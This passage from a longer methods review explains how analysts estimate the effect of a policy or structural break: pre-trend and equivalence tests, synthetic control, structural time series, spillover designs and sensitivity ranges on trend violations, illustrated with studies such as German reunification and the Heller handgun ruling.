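If a model drifts and passes the backtest by luck, its error after the break may be larger than usual. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (Roth 2018), an early draft of the same work, traces this to the last observation before the treatment, which affects both the test and the estimate.

Suppose a series rises by 2 per period and the analyst again forecasts its last value. This time the noise is temporary and independent in each period, with a variance of 0.5, and the break has no effect. Let y₋₁ and y₀ be the last two values before the break and y₁ the first one after it. The backtest error is y₀ − y₋₁ and the estimated effect is y₁ − y₀, each with a standard error of 1. If y₀ is low by chance, the backtest error is smaller, so the model is more likely to pass, but the estimated effect is larger. The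 model passes 48 percent of the time. The estimated effect averages 2 across all cases but 2.4 among those that pass.

Roth considered a drift that checks would detect half the time in each of the 12 published studies. He found that keeping only results that passed the checks made the bias in the first period after treatment worse in nine studies and more than doubled it in one. It also made the bias in the average effect over all later periods worse in ten studies, by at most 48 percent.

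The distortion depends on the kind of noise. If shocks are permanent, as in the earlier example with a drift of 0.5, the last observation contains no temporary error, and a pass does not change the expected error after the break. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) offers a test for difference-in-differences that avoids the distortion when errors are independent and have equal variance. That test removes only the error the distortion adds, so the estimate in the example would still be wrong by 2. Roth shows that when there is no drift, selecting on a pass leaves the estimate unbiased but makes conventional intervals slightly too wide.

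Publishing only the studies that pass removes some biased ones, but those that remain are more biased on average. Suppose half of all studies have no drift and the other half have the drift of 2 from the example. If all were published, the average bias would be 1. Publishing only those that pass lowers it to 0.81, because the test removes about half of the biased studies. If the drift is 0.5 instead, the test removes few of them, and selection raises the average bias from 0.25 to 0.28. Selection also raises the average bias, from 1.80 to 1.98, if nine in ten studies have a drift of 2. Roth concludes more generally that selection helps least when most studies are biased to begin with or when the test has little power.

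### When earlier trends are informative

Parallel trends before treatment are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends after it, as Kahn-Lang and Lang argued in 2020 in a paper that Cerqua cites. The 2014 flood is an example of the first point, and the fixed petrol price is an example of the second. Whether parallel earlier trends are informative depends largely on why some units received the treatment and others did not.

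Suppose a training programme admits people whose average earnings over the past two years were low. Some of them always earn little, while others had bad luck, which lowered the group's earnings by an average of $2,000 in each year. The gap between them and other workers was then the same in both years, so a check of earlier trends finds no difference in trend. In the third year their luck returns to normal and their average earnings rise by $2,000, even if the training was useless.

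More data would not reveal the problem, because the true difference in earlier trends is exactly zero. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) shows that this can happen when outcomes depend on their own past values, and that parallel trends generally fail under selection rules that treat the earlier years alike. *Back to Feedback* (2025) reaches a similar result in a three-period model, where the check detects selection on how an unobserved factor changed before treatment, but the bias depends on selection on the factor's level.

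In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out what parallel trends require under different kinds of selection. If researchers allow any form of selection, parallel trends hold only if everyone's untreated outcome changes by the same amount. If people enter a programme because of past shocks to their earnings, those shocks have to be permanent on average, since temporary shocks fade with or without the programme. If people enter because of lasting characteristics, such as education, the average change in untreated outcomes only has to be the same for people with different characteristics.

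Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026) show in *When Should Pre-trends Be Parallel?* that earlier trends can be uninformative even without a structural break, unless selection meets specific restrictions. For the training programme, selection on education would be a favourable case. If less educated workers kept pace with others before the programme and nothing else changed, they would probably have continued to do so without it.

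Even in a single national series, where there are no units to choose among, governments choose when to act. Suppose road deaths vary around 100 a year with no trend, and a government lowers the speed limit after a year with 130. An analyst who forecasts another 130 will credit the new limit with saving 30 lives even if it saved none, because deaths would have returned to about 100 anyway. If the analyst backtests this method from every earlier year, the errors will average close to zero because good and bad years balance. The analyst should instead start the pretend breaks after unusually bad years, when a government might have acted. Estimates of excess deaths in a pandemic largely avoid this problem, because the previous year's death count does not determine when a pandemic starts.

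### Making the analyst show that drift is small

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis of no drift, so noisy data make it easier to pass. In an equivalence test, the analyst instead chooses the largest tolerable drift, Δ, and starts from the hypothesis that the true drift is at least Δ in either direction. The model passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. In a simple version at the 5 percent level, the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the drift must lie between −Δ and Δ. With noisy data, the interval is too wide to fit and the model fails.

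*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops several such tests and finds that they have high power in sufficiently large samples. When applied to data from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2004 study of police and crime, the tests cast doubt on the estimated effects. Differences in trend that the usual checks could not detect may have been enough to produce those effects.

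The cost is a large amount of data. Return to the series whose changes have a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of drift from n one-step errors has a standard error of 1/√n, so its 90 percent interval extends 1.645/√n either side. With ten errors or fewer, that is more than 0.5, and the analyst cannot show that the drift is below 0.5 even if the estimate is exactly zero. If the true drift is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing requires:

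n = (2.93/Δ)²

For a Δ of 0.5, this is 35 errors, or almost three years of monthly data. But a drift of 0.5 a month adds up to an error of 4 after eight months. Keeping that error below 1 requires a Δ of 0.125 and about 550 errors, or 46 years of monthly data. Doubling the horizon while tolerating the same error would quadruple the data required.

A panel can supply the errors much faster. About 550 schools observed for one period would be enough if their errors were independent, but a shock that reached all of them would count as only one observation. With a single series, an analyst may be unable to show from the data that the drift is small. The analyst can still usefully report how large a drift the backtest would probably have detected, and Roth provides software to calculate this.

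A passed backtest supports a forecast only if small earlier drift is evidence about later drift. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) explicitly assumes such a link between violations of parallel trends before and after treatment. This assumption, called conditional extrapolation, applies only to studies that pass a preliminary test. Under it, the paper's confidence intervals remain valid in large samples when only studies that pass are kept, and they are wider when the earlier violations are larger. Researchers cannot confirm the assumption with data from before treatment, so they have to defend it with what they know about the case.

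## Fourth view: the model's own past needs comparison series beside it

Economists who favour comparison series argue that a forecast from a series' own past is not enough, because only a series observed after the break and unaffected by it can show what else happened then. Suppose petrol prices rise after a city abolishes bus fares. A backtest on the city's own earlier passenger counts cannot reveal that rise, but later counts from similar cities that kept their fares do reflect it.

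Backtests are still useful under this view, but they test whether the affected and comparison series moved together, not whether the affected series was predictable. If an unforeseen recession hits both, the comparison series may track the affected series throughout the decline.

### How synthetic control chooses weights

Often no single city or country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, uses a weighted average of several unaffected units instead. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights that minimise

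Σₘ vₘ (X₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)²

Here X₁ₘ is the affected unit's pre-break value of characteristic m, Xⱼₘ is the same characteristic in comparison unit j, and wⱼ is that unit's weight. The number vₘ is larger for characteristics that predict the outcome better. The counterfactual after the break is the weighted average of what happened in the comparison units:

Estimated effect in period t = Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

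Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, used this method to estimate how reunification in 1990 affected income per person in West Germany, drawing on 16 other industrialised countries. Austria gets a weight of 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11, the Netherlands 0.09 and the other eleven countries zero (reprinted in Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*). A linear regression on the same data also amounts to a weighted average, but it gives Greece a weight of −0.09 and Portugal −0.08. Negative weights let a regression extrapolate beyond the range of the comparison countries, which synthetic control rules out.

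The method matches only the characteristics the analyst has data on. The argument for trusting it further is that two series are unlikely to move together for decades unless their unobserved causes are also similar. This argument applies only when the pre-break period is long.

### Structural time series with outside predictors

Synthetic control makes no separate forecast from the affected series' own trend. Bayesian structural time series, which Kay Brodersen and colleagues at Google applied to this problem in 2015, combine the two kinds of information:

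yₜ = μₜ + sₜ + βxₜ + noise

Here μₜ is a trend that can drift, sₜ is the seasonal pattern, and xₜ contains the comparison series, called predictors. The analyst estimates the model on pre-break data and then forecasts using the values of xₜ observed after the break. Many candidate predictors may be irrelevant, so the model gives each one some prior probability of having a coefficient of exactly zero. The forecast averages over the possible sets of predictors, and its interval includes the uncertainty about which predictors matter. The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one.

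Being free to choose the coefficients matters when the comparison series is only loosely related to the affected one. Suppose forecasts of the two series from their own pasts have errors with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ. Subtracting the comparison's error in full leaves a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is an improvement only if ρ is above 0.5. Subtracting only ρ times that error leaves σ²(1 − ρ²), which is never worse than σ². With a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the full error raises the variance to 1.4σ², while subtracting the scaled error lowers it to 0.91σ².

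Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2022), in *Do We Exploit all Information for Counterfactual Analysis?*, go further with many comparison series. They remove each series' trend and seasonal pattern, estimate the factors shared by all the series, and then use what remains of the comparison series to predict what remains of the affected one. Like the other methods, theirs assumes that the break did not affect the comparison series.

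### Placebo tests on German reunification

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in a draft of *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, describe a placebo test in time, which is a backtest that includes the comparison countries. They pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, chose the weights for the comparison countries using only earlier data, and compared income per person in West Germany and its synthetic version over the following years. The two did not diverge noticeably. Pretend dates of 1970 and 1975 gave the same result, and the published article uses 1975. With the actual reunification date of 1990, the two moved steadily apart after 1992. By 2003, according to the draft, income per person was about 11 percent higher in the synthetic West Germany than in the real one.

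The pretend date of 1970 is a useful test because the oil crisis of 1973 came soon after it. A forecast from West Germany's growth in the 1960s could not have allowed for that crisis, whereas the comparison countries also went through it. Still, the test covers one country and three dates with overlapping windows, and Abadie and colleagues judged the result from graphs.

The test across units treats each comparison country as if it had reunified in 1990. Some countries' synthetic versions fit badly even before 1990. For example, Switzerland was the richest country for most of that period, so no average of the others could match it. Abadie and colleagues therefore divide each country's typical gap after 1990 by its typical gap before. West Germany has the largest ratio of the 17 countries, which gives a p-value of 1/17, or about 0.06, the lowest possible with 17 countries.

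Francis, in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that Abadie and colleagues removed countries that did poorly in the 1990s from the pool, which may exaggerate the cost of reunification. Abadie and colleagues explain in the draft that they left out Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises and Ireland because of its boom, and that all three would have received zero weight anyway. Zero weights answer the objection for the estimated effect but not for the ranking, because Finland and Sweden might have had larger ratios than West Germany. If both did, West Germany would rank third of 20, with a p-value of 0.15.

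Francis also noticed that the income figures were in current dollars, not the constant 2002 dollars stated in the article. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) corrected this in *Erratum*. Dividing both lines by the same price index leaves the percentage effects unchanged, and adjusting for inflation before choosing the weights gives nearly identical results.

The rankings are also more fragile than the main estimate for a computational reason. *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* reports that the cross-validation used to choose the weights can have many solutions when there are more predictors than countries with positive weights. Under every solution, estimated West German income without reunification was above its actual level, but the results of the test across countries varied considerably.

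### What a comparison group cancels

Cerqua derives an exact expression for the error of an estimate that uses both forecasts and comparison units. Write each unit's outcome without the break as a forecast plus a forecast error:

Yᵢ(0) = m̂ᵢ + rᵢ

The estimated effect is the average outcome of the affected units minus the weighted average of the comparison units. The affected units' outcomes consist of Y(0) plus the true effect, so subtracting the true effect leaves only the difference in Y(0) between the groups. Substituting the expression above gives:

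Estimated effect − true effect = (difference in average m̂) + (difference in average r)

The difference in m̂ is the imbalance in forecasts. The analyst can calculate this imbalance and reduce it by choosing other comparison units or weights, but can't calculate the difference in r after the break, because it includes the affected units' unobserved forecast errors. If the analyst compares changes since the last period before the break, the forecasts in the expression become forecasts of changes, and the difference in r stays the same.

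Suppose passenger numbers were 100 in 2017, both in the city that abolished fares and in the comparison cities, and the forecast for 2018 is 103 in both. Suppose also that the true effect of free travel is to add 6. Because the forecasts are the same, only a difference in forecast errors can bias the estimate of that effect.

| Effect of petrol prices | City's outcome | Comparison outcome | Effect estimated from comparison | Effect estimated from forecast alone |
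|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 103 | 6 | 6 |
| +5 everywhere | 114 | 108 | 6 | 11 |
| +5 in the city, +2 in the others | 114 | 105 | 9 | 11 |
| None in the city, +5 in the others | 109 | 108 | 1 | 6 |

The shared shock cancels out, although both forecasts were 5 too low, while the unequal shock leaves an error of 3. In the last row, the comparison introduces an error that the forecast alone would not have had. An analyst backtesting this design should therefore score the difference between the two groups' forecast errors, because a model that predicts neither group well can still produce a good estimate.

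### A test against a randomised experiment

Cerqua applied the approach to the National Supported Work programme, which offered subsidised jobs and training to disadvantaged Americans in the 1970s. The programme assigned places at random, so the men who missed out show what would have happened to the 185 participants without it. Cerqua tried to reproduce the experimental result using 15,992 men from a national survey instead of these randomised controls.

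A machine learning model forecast what each man would have earned without the programme. Cerqua trained one version on the survey men's earnings in 1978, after the programme, but left out each man's own earnings when forecasting them. Another version was trained only on changes in earnings between 1974 and 1975. Cerqua then either matched each participant to survey men with similar forecasts, or reweighted the survey men so that their average forecast and average squared forecast equalled the participants'. Both versions used the survey men's actual 1978 earnings to estimate the effect.

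| Comparison group | Effect on 1978 earnings | Effect on change since 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | $1,794 | $1,529 |
| Matched on forecasts trained with 1978 earnings | $1,651 | $1,661 |
| Reweighted on forecasts trained with 1978 earnings | $1,423 | $1,468 |
| Matched on forecasts trained only on earlier years | $1,135 | $961 |
| Reweighted on forecasts trained only on earlier years | $685 | $412 |

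Forecasts trained only on earlier years did clearly worse. Using forecast changes in earnings instead of forecast levels improved their estimates of the effect on the change since 1975, but only to $994 and $930. This is awkward for anyone who wants to choose a comparison group before seeing outcomes. But the test was hard, because two years of earlier earnings allowed only a one-year forecast, which Cerqua had to use as a stand-in for earnings three years ahead. Two years were also too few to backtest a three-year forecast.

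The experimental estimates have standard errors of about $700, so small differences between methods mean little. Matching on the probability of joining the programme, a more traditional approach, put the effect on 1978 earnings at $1,991, which is $196 from the experimental result. The best of Cerqua's estimates was $143 away. The traditional approach therefore came no closer to the experimental result, although it matched the men's earlier characteristics much more closely.

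### When the break reaches the comparison series

A national law or a pandemic may leave no series unaffected. If the break raised the comparison series by 2 and the affected series by 6, the comparison gives 4, the difference between the two effects. A break can also affect some comparison units indirectly. Abadie and colleagues acknowledge that reunification may have hurt the economies of the countries in their synthetic West Germany, which would make the estimated cost too low.

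Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, work out which effects each approach can recover when there are such spillovers. Y(d, s) is a unit's outcome, where d is 1 if the policy applies to that unit and s measures its exposure to other units under the policy. Pre-break data contain only Y(0, 0), the outcome with neither policy nor exposure, so a forecast can supply only Y(0, 0). An untreated unit with the same exposure supplies Y(0, s) instead.

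| Effect | Definition | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on a treated unit | Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) | A forecast, or untreated units known to be unexposed |
| Spillover on an untreated unit | Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0) | A forecast, or untreated units known to be unexposed |
| Direct effect at exposure s | Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | Untreated units known to have the same exposure |

Celli and colleagues compare the approaches but don't merge them into one estimator. An analyst who knows each unit's exposure can use both. If a treated county gains 5 from its own treatment and 1.2 from a treated neighbour, a forecast gives the total effect of 6.2, a comparison with equally exposed untreated counties gives the direct effect of 5, and the difference of 1.2 is the spillover. An analyst who doesn't know the exposures can still use forecasts to estimate the average total effect on treated units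 and on the whole population, but can't separate the direct effect from the spillover.

They used these two numbers in a simulation with 3,109 US counties, of which 200 received the treatment. When the analyst knew which counties shared a border with a treated one, the control-based estimates had almost no bias and were far more precise than the forecasts. When the analyst instead assumed that spillovers reached only counties whose centres were within 30 km, 826 of the 928 exposed untreated counties went into the comparison group. The estimated average effect on all counties was then 0.41 below the true value of 0.77. The two forecasting methods had biases of only 0.03 and 0.06.

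Celli and colleagues stress the bias, but their results also show how much the forecasts varied. The standard deviations of the two forecasting methods were 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.01 for the control-based estimate. The control-based estimate missed half the effect, but its root mean square error, about 0.41, was still lower than that of either forecasting method. The simulation includes random shocks shared by all the counties, which do not average out.

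The same problem affects their re-analysis of police protection in Buenos Aires, which Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied in 2004. After a terrorist attack in July 1994, the government stationed police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. The data cover 876 city blocks, 37 of them with protected institutions. In August, protected blocks had about 2 fewer car thefts than forecast, adjacent blocks had 6 fewer, and blocks further away had 33 more. Celli and colleagues interpret the increase as displacement, which would mean that protection raised car theft overall. Their control-based estimate, which assumes that blocks more than two away were unaffected, shows a small and statistically insignificant fall overall.

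An ordinary rise in car theft across the city would look the same as displacement in these forecasts. The data begin in April 1994, so only a few months were available for estimating the normal level of theft in August. A placebo test on the last month before the protection found mostly small gaps, but it could not detect a shock in August. If the distant blocks were unaffected, their excess of 0.041 thefts per block is forecast error. If the protected blocks shared that error, the effect on them was −0.090 thefts per block rather than −0.049.

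### A good fit before the break can fail after it

Comparison series replace one stability assumption with another. The affected series no longer has to continue its own trend, but its relation to the comparison series has to continue. Suppose each series responds to a shared factor f, such as the petrol price, with a sensitivity λ. As Liu and Xu (2026) show in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, the error of a difference-in-differences estimate then includes:

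(λ₁ − λ̄)(fₜ − f̄)

Here λ₁ is the affected unit's sensitivity, λ̄ is the comparison units' average sensitivity, and f̄ is the factor's average before the break. In the bus table, a price effect of 5 produces an error of 3 because the sensitivity is 1 in the city and 0.4 elsewhere. In the earlier example of a fixed petrol price, fₜ − f̄ is zero at every pretend break, so this comparison would also pass every backtest.

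Synthetic control can do better if the factor moved enough before the break for the weights to match the affected unit's sensitivity. But an average with weights between 0 and 1 cannot be more sensitive than the most sensitive comparison unit. Liu and Xu simulated a treated unit that was much more sensitive to a drifting factor than any of the 38 comparison units. Their 90 percent intervals covered the true effect 21 percent of the time with synthetic control and 30 percent with difference-in-differences. Coverage was 88 percent with a model that estimated the factors and used the right number of them.

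### When a ranking across units is valid

Ranking the affected unit's error against other units' errors has an advantage over ranking it against its own earlier errors, because the other units face the same period. If a recession makes every series harder to predict, the earlier errors understate the errors to expect, but the other units' errors grow too. In Liu and Xu's simulations, when errors became noisier after the break or followed random walks, intervals from the test by Chernozhukov and colleagues, which ranks residuals over time, covered the true effect 72 to 76 percent of the time instead of the nominal 90. Intervals based on comparisons across units kept their guaranteed coverage.

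That guarantee requires the units' prediction errors to be exchangeable if the break had no effect. In other words, the affected unit must be no harder to predict than the others. If a government chose the affected unit at random, the random choice justifies the ranking instead. Liu and Xu add conditions on how the analyst runs the test:

- The same estimator, settings and rule for choosing comparison units must apply to every unit. The analyst should fix the settings in advance or choose them by a rule that treats all units alike.
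- The affected unit must stay in the pool when another unit takes its place as the pretend case.
- The analyst must not drop units because their pre-break fit is poor.

One ranking in the 2011 reunification draft violates the last condition. It discards countries whose pre-1990 error was more than three times West Germany's, so the comparison group depends on West Germany's own fit. The ranking by ratios avoids this problem because it keeps every country.

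Following these rules does not make the units comparable. Liu and Xu give the example of California's tobacco control programme of 1988, with 38 other states for comparison. Suppose the programme had no effect, the data contain no noise, and only California responds to a factor that changes after 1988. In a difference-in-differences comparison, California's error is the factor's full effect. When the test treats another state as if it had adopted the programme, California is one of that state's 38 comparison states, so the error is only 1/38 as large. California therefore ranks first of 39, which gives a p-value of 0.026 for a programme that had no effect.

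Liu and Xu recommend looking for such differences by backtesting every unit on the last few dates before the break and ranking the affected unit's errors among the others'. With four dates and a 10 percent threshold, chance alone should produce 0.4 rejections on average, so repeated rejections suggest that the affected unit is harder to predict. In the California example, the factor did not move until after 1988, so all four dates would pass.

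## Fifth view: the answer should be a range set by how far trends might bend

Most estimates of a break's effect assume that, without the break, either the series' own trend or its relation to comparison series would have continued exactly. Charles Manski and John Pepper proposed assuming instead that the pattern would have changed by no more than a stated amount. The estimated effect is then a range, which widens as the analyst allows more change. A backtest shows how much the pattern changed before the break, which helps the analyst choose that limit.

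### Bounded variation

In the United States, right-to-carry laws make it easier to carry a concealed handgun. Dozens of studies had disagreed about how these laws affect crime. *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) examines violent and property crime in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. It uses "bounded-variation" assumptions, which limit how much crime rates without the law could differ between dates or between states. If the limit is set to zero, the assumption becomes a familiar exact one.

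| What the assumption limits | Meaning of a zero allowance |
|---|---|
| Change in one state's Y(0) between two dates | Y(0) would have stayed at its earlier level |
| Difference in Y(0) between two states on the same date | Both states would have had the same outcome |
| Difference between two states' changes in Y(0) | Parallel trends |

Suppose a city's bus use rose from 100 to 109 after it abolished fares, while bus use in comparison cities rose from 98 to 101. If the city's bus use would otherwise have changed by at most 4, Y(0) is between 96 and 104. If it would have ended up within 4 of the comparison cities' level, Y(0) is between 97 and 105. If its change would have been within 2 of theirs, Y(0) is between 101 and 105. Under all three assumptions, Y(0) is between 101 and 104, so the effect is between 5 and 8.

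The data can sometimes show that the assumptions conflict. If the analyst allowed the city's own bus use to change by only 0.5, Y(0) would be between 99.5 and 100.5. That range does not overlap the range from 101 to 105, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

Manski and Pepper used the largest departure from parallel trends before the law to set the limit on how much states' changes could differ. Under the assumptions they considered worth examining, right-to-carry laws increased some crimes and decreased others, and for some crimes the effect varied over time. These findings depend on the limits chosen, so a reader who thinks crime could have diverged more between the states would get wider ranges.

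### Limiting the drift by its past size

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed this idea for difference-in-differences and similar designs. Without the break, the two groups' changes between the last pre-break period and period t would have differed by δₜ. The estimated effect in period t is the true effect plus δₜ, so placebo effects are estimates of δ before the break. If δₜ lies between L and U after the break, the true effect lies between the estimate minus U and the estimate minus L.

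One of their restrictions, called relative magnitudes, limits how much δ can change from one period to the next after the break:

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (the largest |δₛ₊₁ − δₛ| before the break)

With M̄ = 1, no yearly deviation after the break can be larger than the largest one before it. Rambachan and Roth consider this a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the break as after it.

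Suppose the largest yearly deviation before the break was 2 points and the estimated effect in the third year after it is 10 points. Ignoring sampling error, M̄ = 1 allows a deviation of up to 2 points in each of the three years. If all three have the same sign, δ can reach 6 or −6, so the true effect is between 4 and 16 points.

| Allowance M̄ | Range for the effect in year three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
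| 0.5 | 7 to 13 |
| 1 | 4 to 16 |
| 1.67 | 0 to 20 |
| 2 | −2 to 22 |

The breakdown value is the allowance at which the range first includes zero. Here it is 10/(3 × 2), or 1.67, so the conclusion that the effect is positive holds unless deviations after the break could have been at least 1.67 times the past maximum. An estimate of 10 in the first year would have a breakdown value of 5, because the drift would have had only one year to build up.

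Knowledge of the case can narrow the range. If another policy that raises the outcome started at the same time as the break, the analyst might assume that δ is not negative. With M̄ = 1, this assumption lowers the top of the range from 16 to 10 and leaves the bottom at 4.

*Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of the guide to the statistical package fect, shows how to apply these restrictions to methods that predict the missing outcomes. The same arithmetic works for a single series if δ is defined as the difference between Y(0) and its forecast.

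### Limiting the bend

The other main restriction, called smoothness, limits how much the slope of δ can change from one period to the next:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M

If M is zero, δ continues in a straight line. Otherwise, the slope can differ from its pre-break value by up to M in the first period after the break, 2M in the second, and so on. After h periods, δ can differ from the straight line by up to M × h(h + 1)/2.

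Suppose the 2-point deviations in the example were part of a steady drift, with δ rising by 2 every year. Extending that drift in a straight line puts δ at 6 in year three, which leaves an effect of 4. With M = 0.5, the effect is between 1 and 7, and the range reaches zero at M = 0.67. The relative-magnitudes range is still 4 to 16, because it also allows the drift to reverse.

If the earlier deviations had instead alternated between +2 and −2, the slope would have changed by 4 every year. The smoothness restriction covers the pre-break period too, so these data rule out any M below 4. With M = 4, δ could be up to 24 points above or below the straight line in year three, which is too wide a range to be useful. Relative magnitudes would still give 4 to 16.

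The relative magnitudes assumption therefore suits a series subject to irregular shocks of a size seen before, and the smoothness assumption suits one subject to slow changes, such as those in labour supply. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) recommends a single estimate from the straight line if the earlier data follow it closely, and a range if they don't. But a close fit before the break doesn't show that the series would have kept following the line afterwards.

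### Problems with the past maximum

An analyst has only noisy estimates of the earlier deviations. Suppose there are five independent estimates with a standard error of 1, and every true deviation is zero. There is an 85 percent chance that the largest estimate will be more than 1 away from zero. An analyst who treated it as the true maximum would allow for drift that never happened.

Rambachan and Roth therefore construct confidence intervals that account for both this noise and the uncertainty about how to extrapolate. In large samples, a 95 percent interval covers each effect in the range at least 95 percent of the time if the restriction holds. Manski and Pepper had crime data for the whole population, so they treated the earlier deviations as known.

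The maximum also depends on a single period. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the restriction so that analysts can use the average past deviation or another weighting. If the four earlier deviations were 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 1, and allowing a drift of 1 point a year gives an effect of 7 to 13. The breakdown value is then 3.33 times the average instead of 1.67 times the maximum, but both equal a drift of 3.33 points a year.

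A more serious problem arises when the past was unusually calm. If the earlier trends were exactly parallel, the relative magnitudes method allows no later deviation, as *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) points out. In the earlier example of fixed petrol prices, the range would not allow for the price rise after the break.

*Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) raises this objection and suggests a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the earlier data, which may have been unusually calm. In the bus example, an analyst might allow 5 points for petrol prices because they had an effect of that size in another country. The range can still miss the true effect if the limit is too small.

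Anticipation can also hide past deviations, as in the fuel tax example. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* notes that the data may therefore not reveal the largest past deviation. If people's preparations offset 3 points of a 5-point deviation, the analyst sees a deviation of 2 points and calculates a range of 4 to 16 instead of −5 to 25.

Other critics find worst-case ranges too pessimistic, because the endpoints are reached only if every deviation is as large as allowed and goes the same way. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (2024) instead assigns probabilities to the possible deviations and updates them using the earlier data. Suppose that, after updating, the analyst believes yearly deviations are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Over three years their sum has a standard deviation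 of √3, so the 95 percent interval for the effect is 6.6 to 13.4, a little over half as wide as 4 to 16. This narrowing depends heavily on independence, because a persistent drift would add up much faster.

### How far can two curves disagree?

Cho sets a range for a single series by limiting which curves could describe it. Cho defines extrapolation uncertainty at a later date t* as the widest disagreement among these curves:

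ω(t*) = the largest |f(t*) − f′(t*)| among curves f and f′ that agree at every pre-break date and have complexity of at most B

Without the limit B, the disagreement would be infinite, because one can always add a curve that is zero at every observed date and arbitrarily large at t*. A function called a kernel, k(t, t′), determines each curve's complexity by setting how similar its values at dates t and t′ should be. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(t − t′)²/b), makes values at nearby dates similar, and a larger b makes the curves smoother.

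Gaussian process regression computes the disagreement. It treats the unknown curve as random, with the kernel as the covariance between its values, and updates it with the pre-break data. The forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. The variance of the curve at t* is:

V = k(t*, t*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

K contains the covariances among the pre-break dates, k* contains those between these dates and t*, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is the amount the data remove. For data without noise, Cho proves that:

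ω(t*) = 2B√V

The forecast plus or minus B√V therefore includes every curve in the class that passes through the data. Cho also proves that no other method using the same data can guarantee a smaller worst-case error over this class.

The band widens because an observation becomes less informative with distance. With one noise-free observation and a Gaussian kernel, the variance h periods later is V = 1 − exp(−2h²/b). If b is 8 and B is 1, the band extends 0.47 either side of the forecast after one period, 0.80 after two and 0.99 after four. It eventually approaches the width it would have without any data.

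The width then stops growing, which is a drawback for a series with a trend. Cho therefore adds a periodic kernel for the seasons and a linear kernel for the trend. The effect of an error in the slope grows as the line extends, so the band keeps widening. More years of earlier data can improve the estimated slope, but they don't shorten the distance from the last observation to the forecast date.

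The choice of kernel also affects how large B must be. In Cho's handgun data, a straight trend with the same variance as the series requires a B of 0.96 with the combined kernel and 3.52 with the Gaussian kernel alone. A band calculated with B = 1 would be far too narrow for that trend under the Gaussian kernel. Cho acknowledges that researchers cannot learn from the data how complex the missing part of the counterfactual is.

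### Simulations and the *Heller* ruling

Cho tested the method on simulated monthly series with 12 to 120 months of data before the break and 12 months after it, running 500 simulations for each length. Some trends came from the family of curves that the method assumes. Others slowed as they grew, or levelled off with a strong seasonal cycle added. Cho compared the method with others, including segmented regression, CausalImpact (software for Bayesian structural time series) and C-ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own past values and errors.

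Cho's 95 percent intervals covered the counterfactual at least 95 percent of the time in every scenario. Segmented regression's coverage fell well short of that. C-ARIMA's came close except when the pre-break period was short, and CausalImpact's dropped below 95 percent when that period was of intermediate length. The methods differed less in the accuracy of their central forecasts.

Some of the high coverage comes from wide intervals. Cho says the intervals were wider than necessary for the two harder kinds of trend and considers this a strength, because they allow for worse cases than the simulated ones. Cho reports bias, squared error and coverage, but not the interval score, which would also have penalised the extra width. The simulated trends followed the same formula before and after the break, so the simulations didn't test what happens when an unforeseen factor appears.

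The main application is to *Heller*, the 2008 ruling that ended Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban. Cho used monthly background checks to measure handgun purchases in D.C. and every state except Hawaii, and fitted a separate model to each. The period after the ruling runs from July to October 2008, which excludes the months after the presidential election.

Over the four months, D.C. had 15.1 more checks per 100,000 people than forecast (95 percent interval, 13.0 to 17.3), or about 90 additional checks. Estimates elsewhere clustered around zero, as expected if the ruling had no immediate practical effect outside D.C. Changing b over a wide range made little difference.

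D.C. is an easy case for any forecasting method because the ban had kept purchases close to zero for decades, and almost any reasonable curve would have stayed there. The other 49 results are a better test because those states had active handgun markets with trends and seasonal patterns. They show no sign of a nationwide shock in those months, though wide intervals also make a result more likely to be compatible with zero.

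Cho also checked purchases of long guns, which the ruling did not cover. The standardised effect in D.C. was 0.25, with an interval of −5.2 to 5.7. The interval includes zero but is too wide to rule out a fairly large effect.

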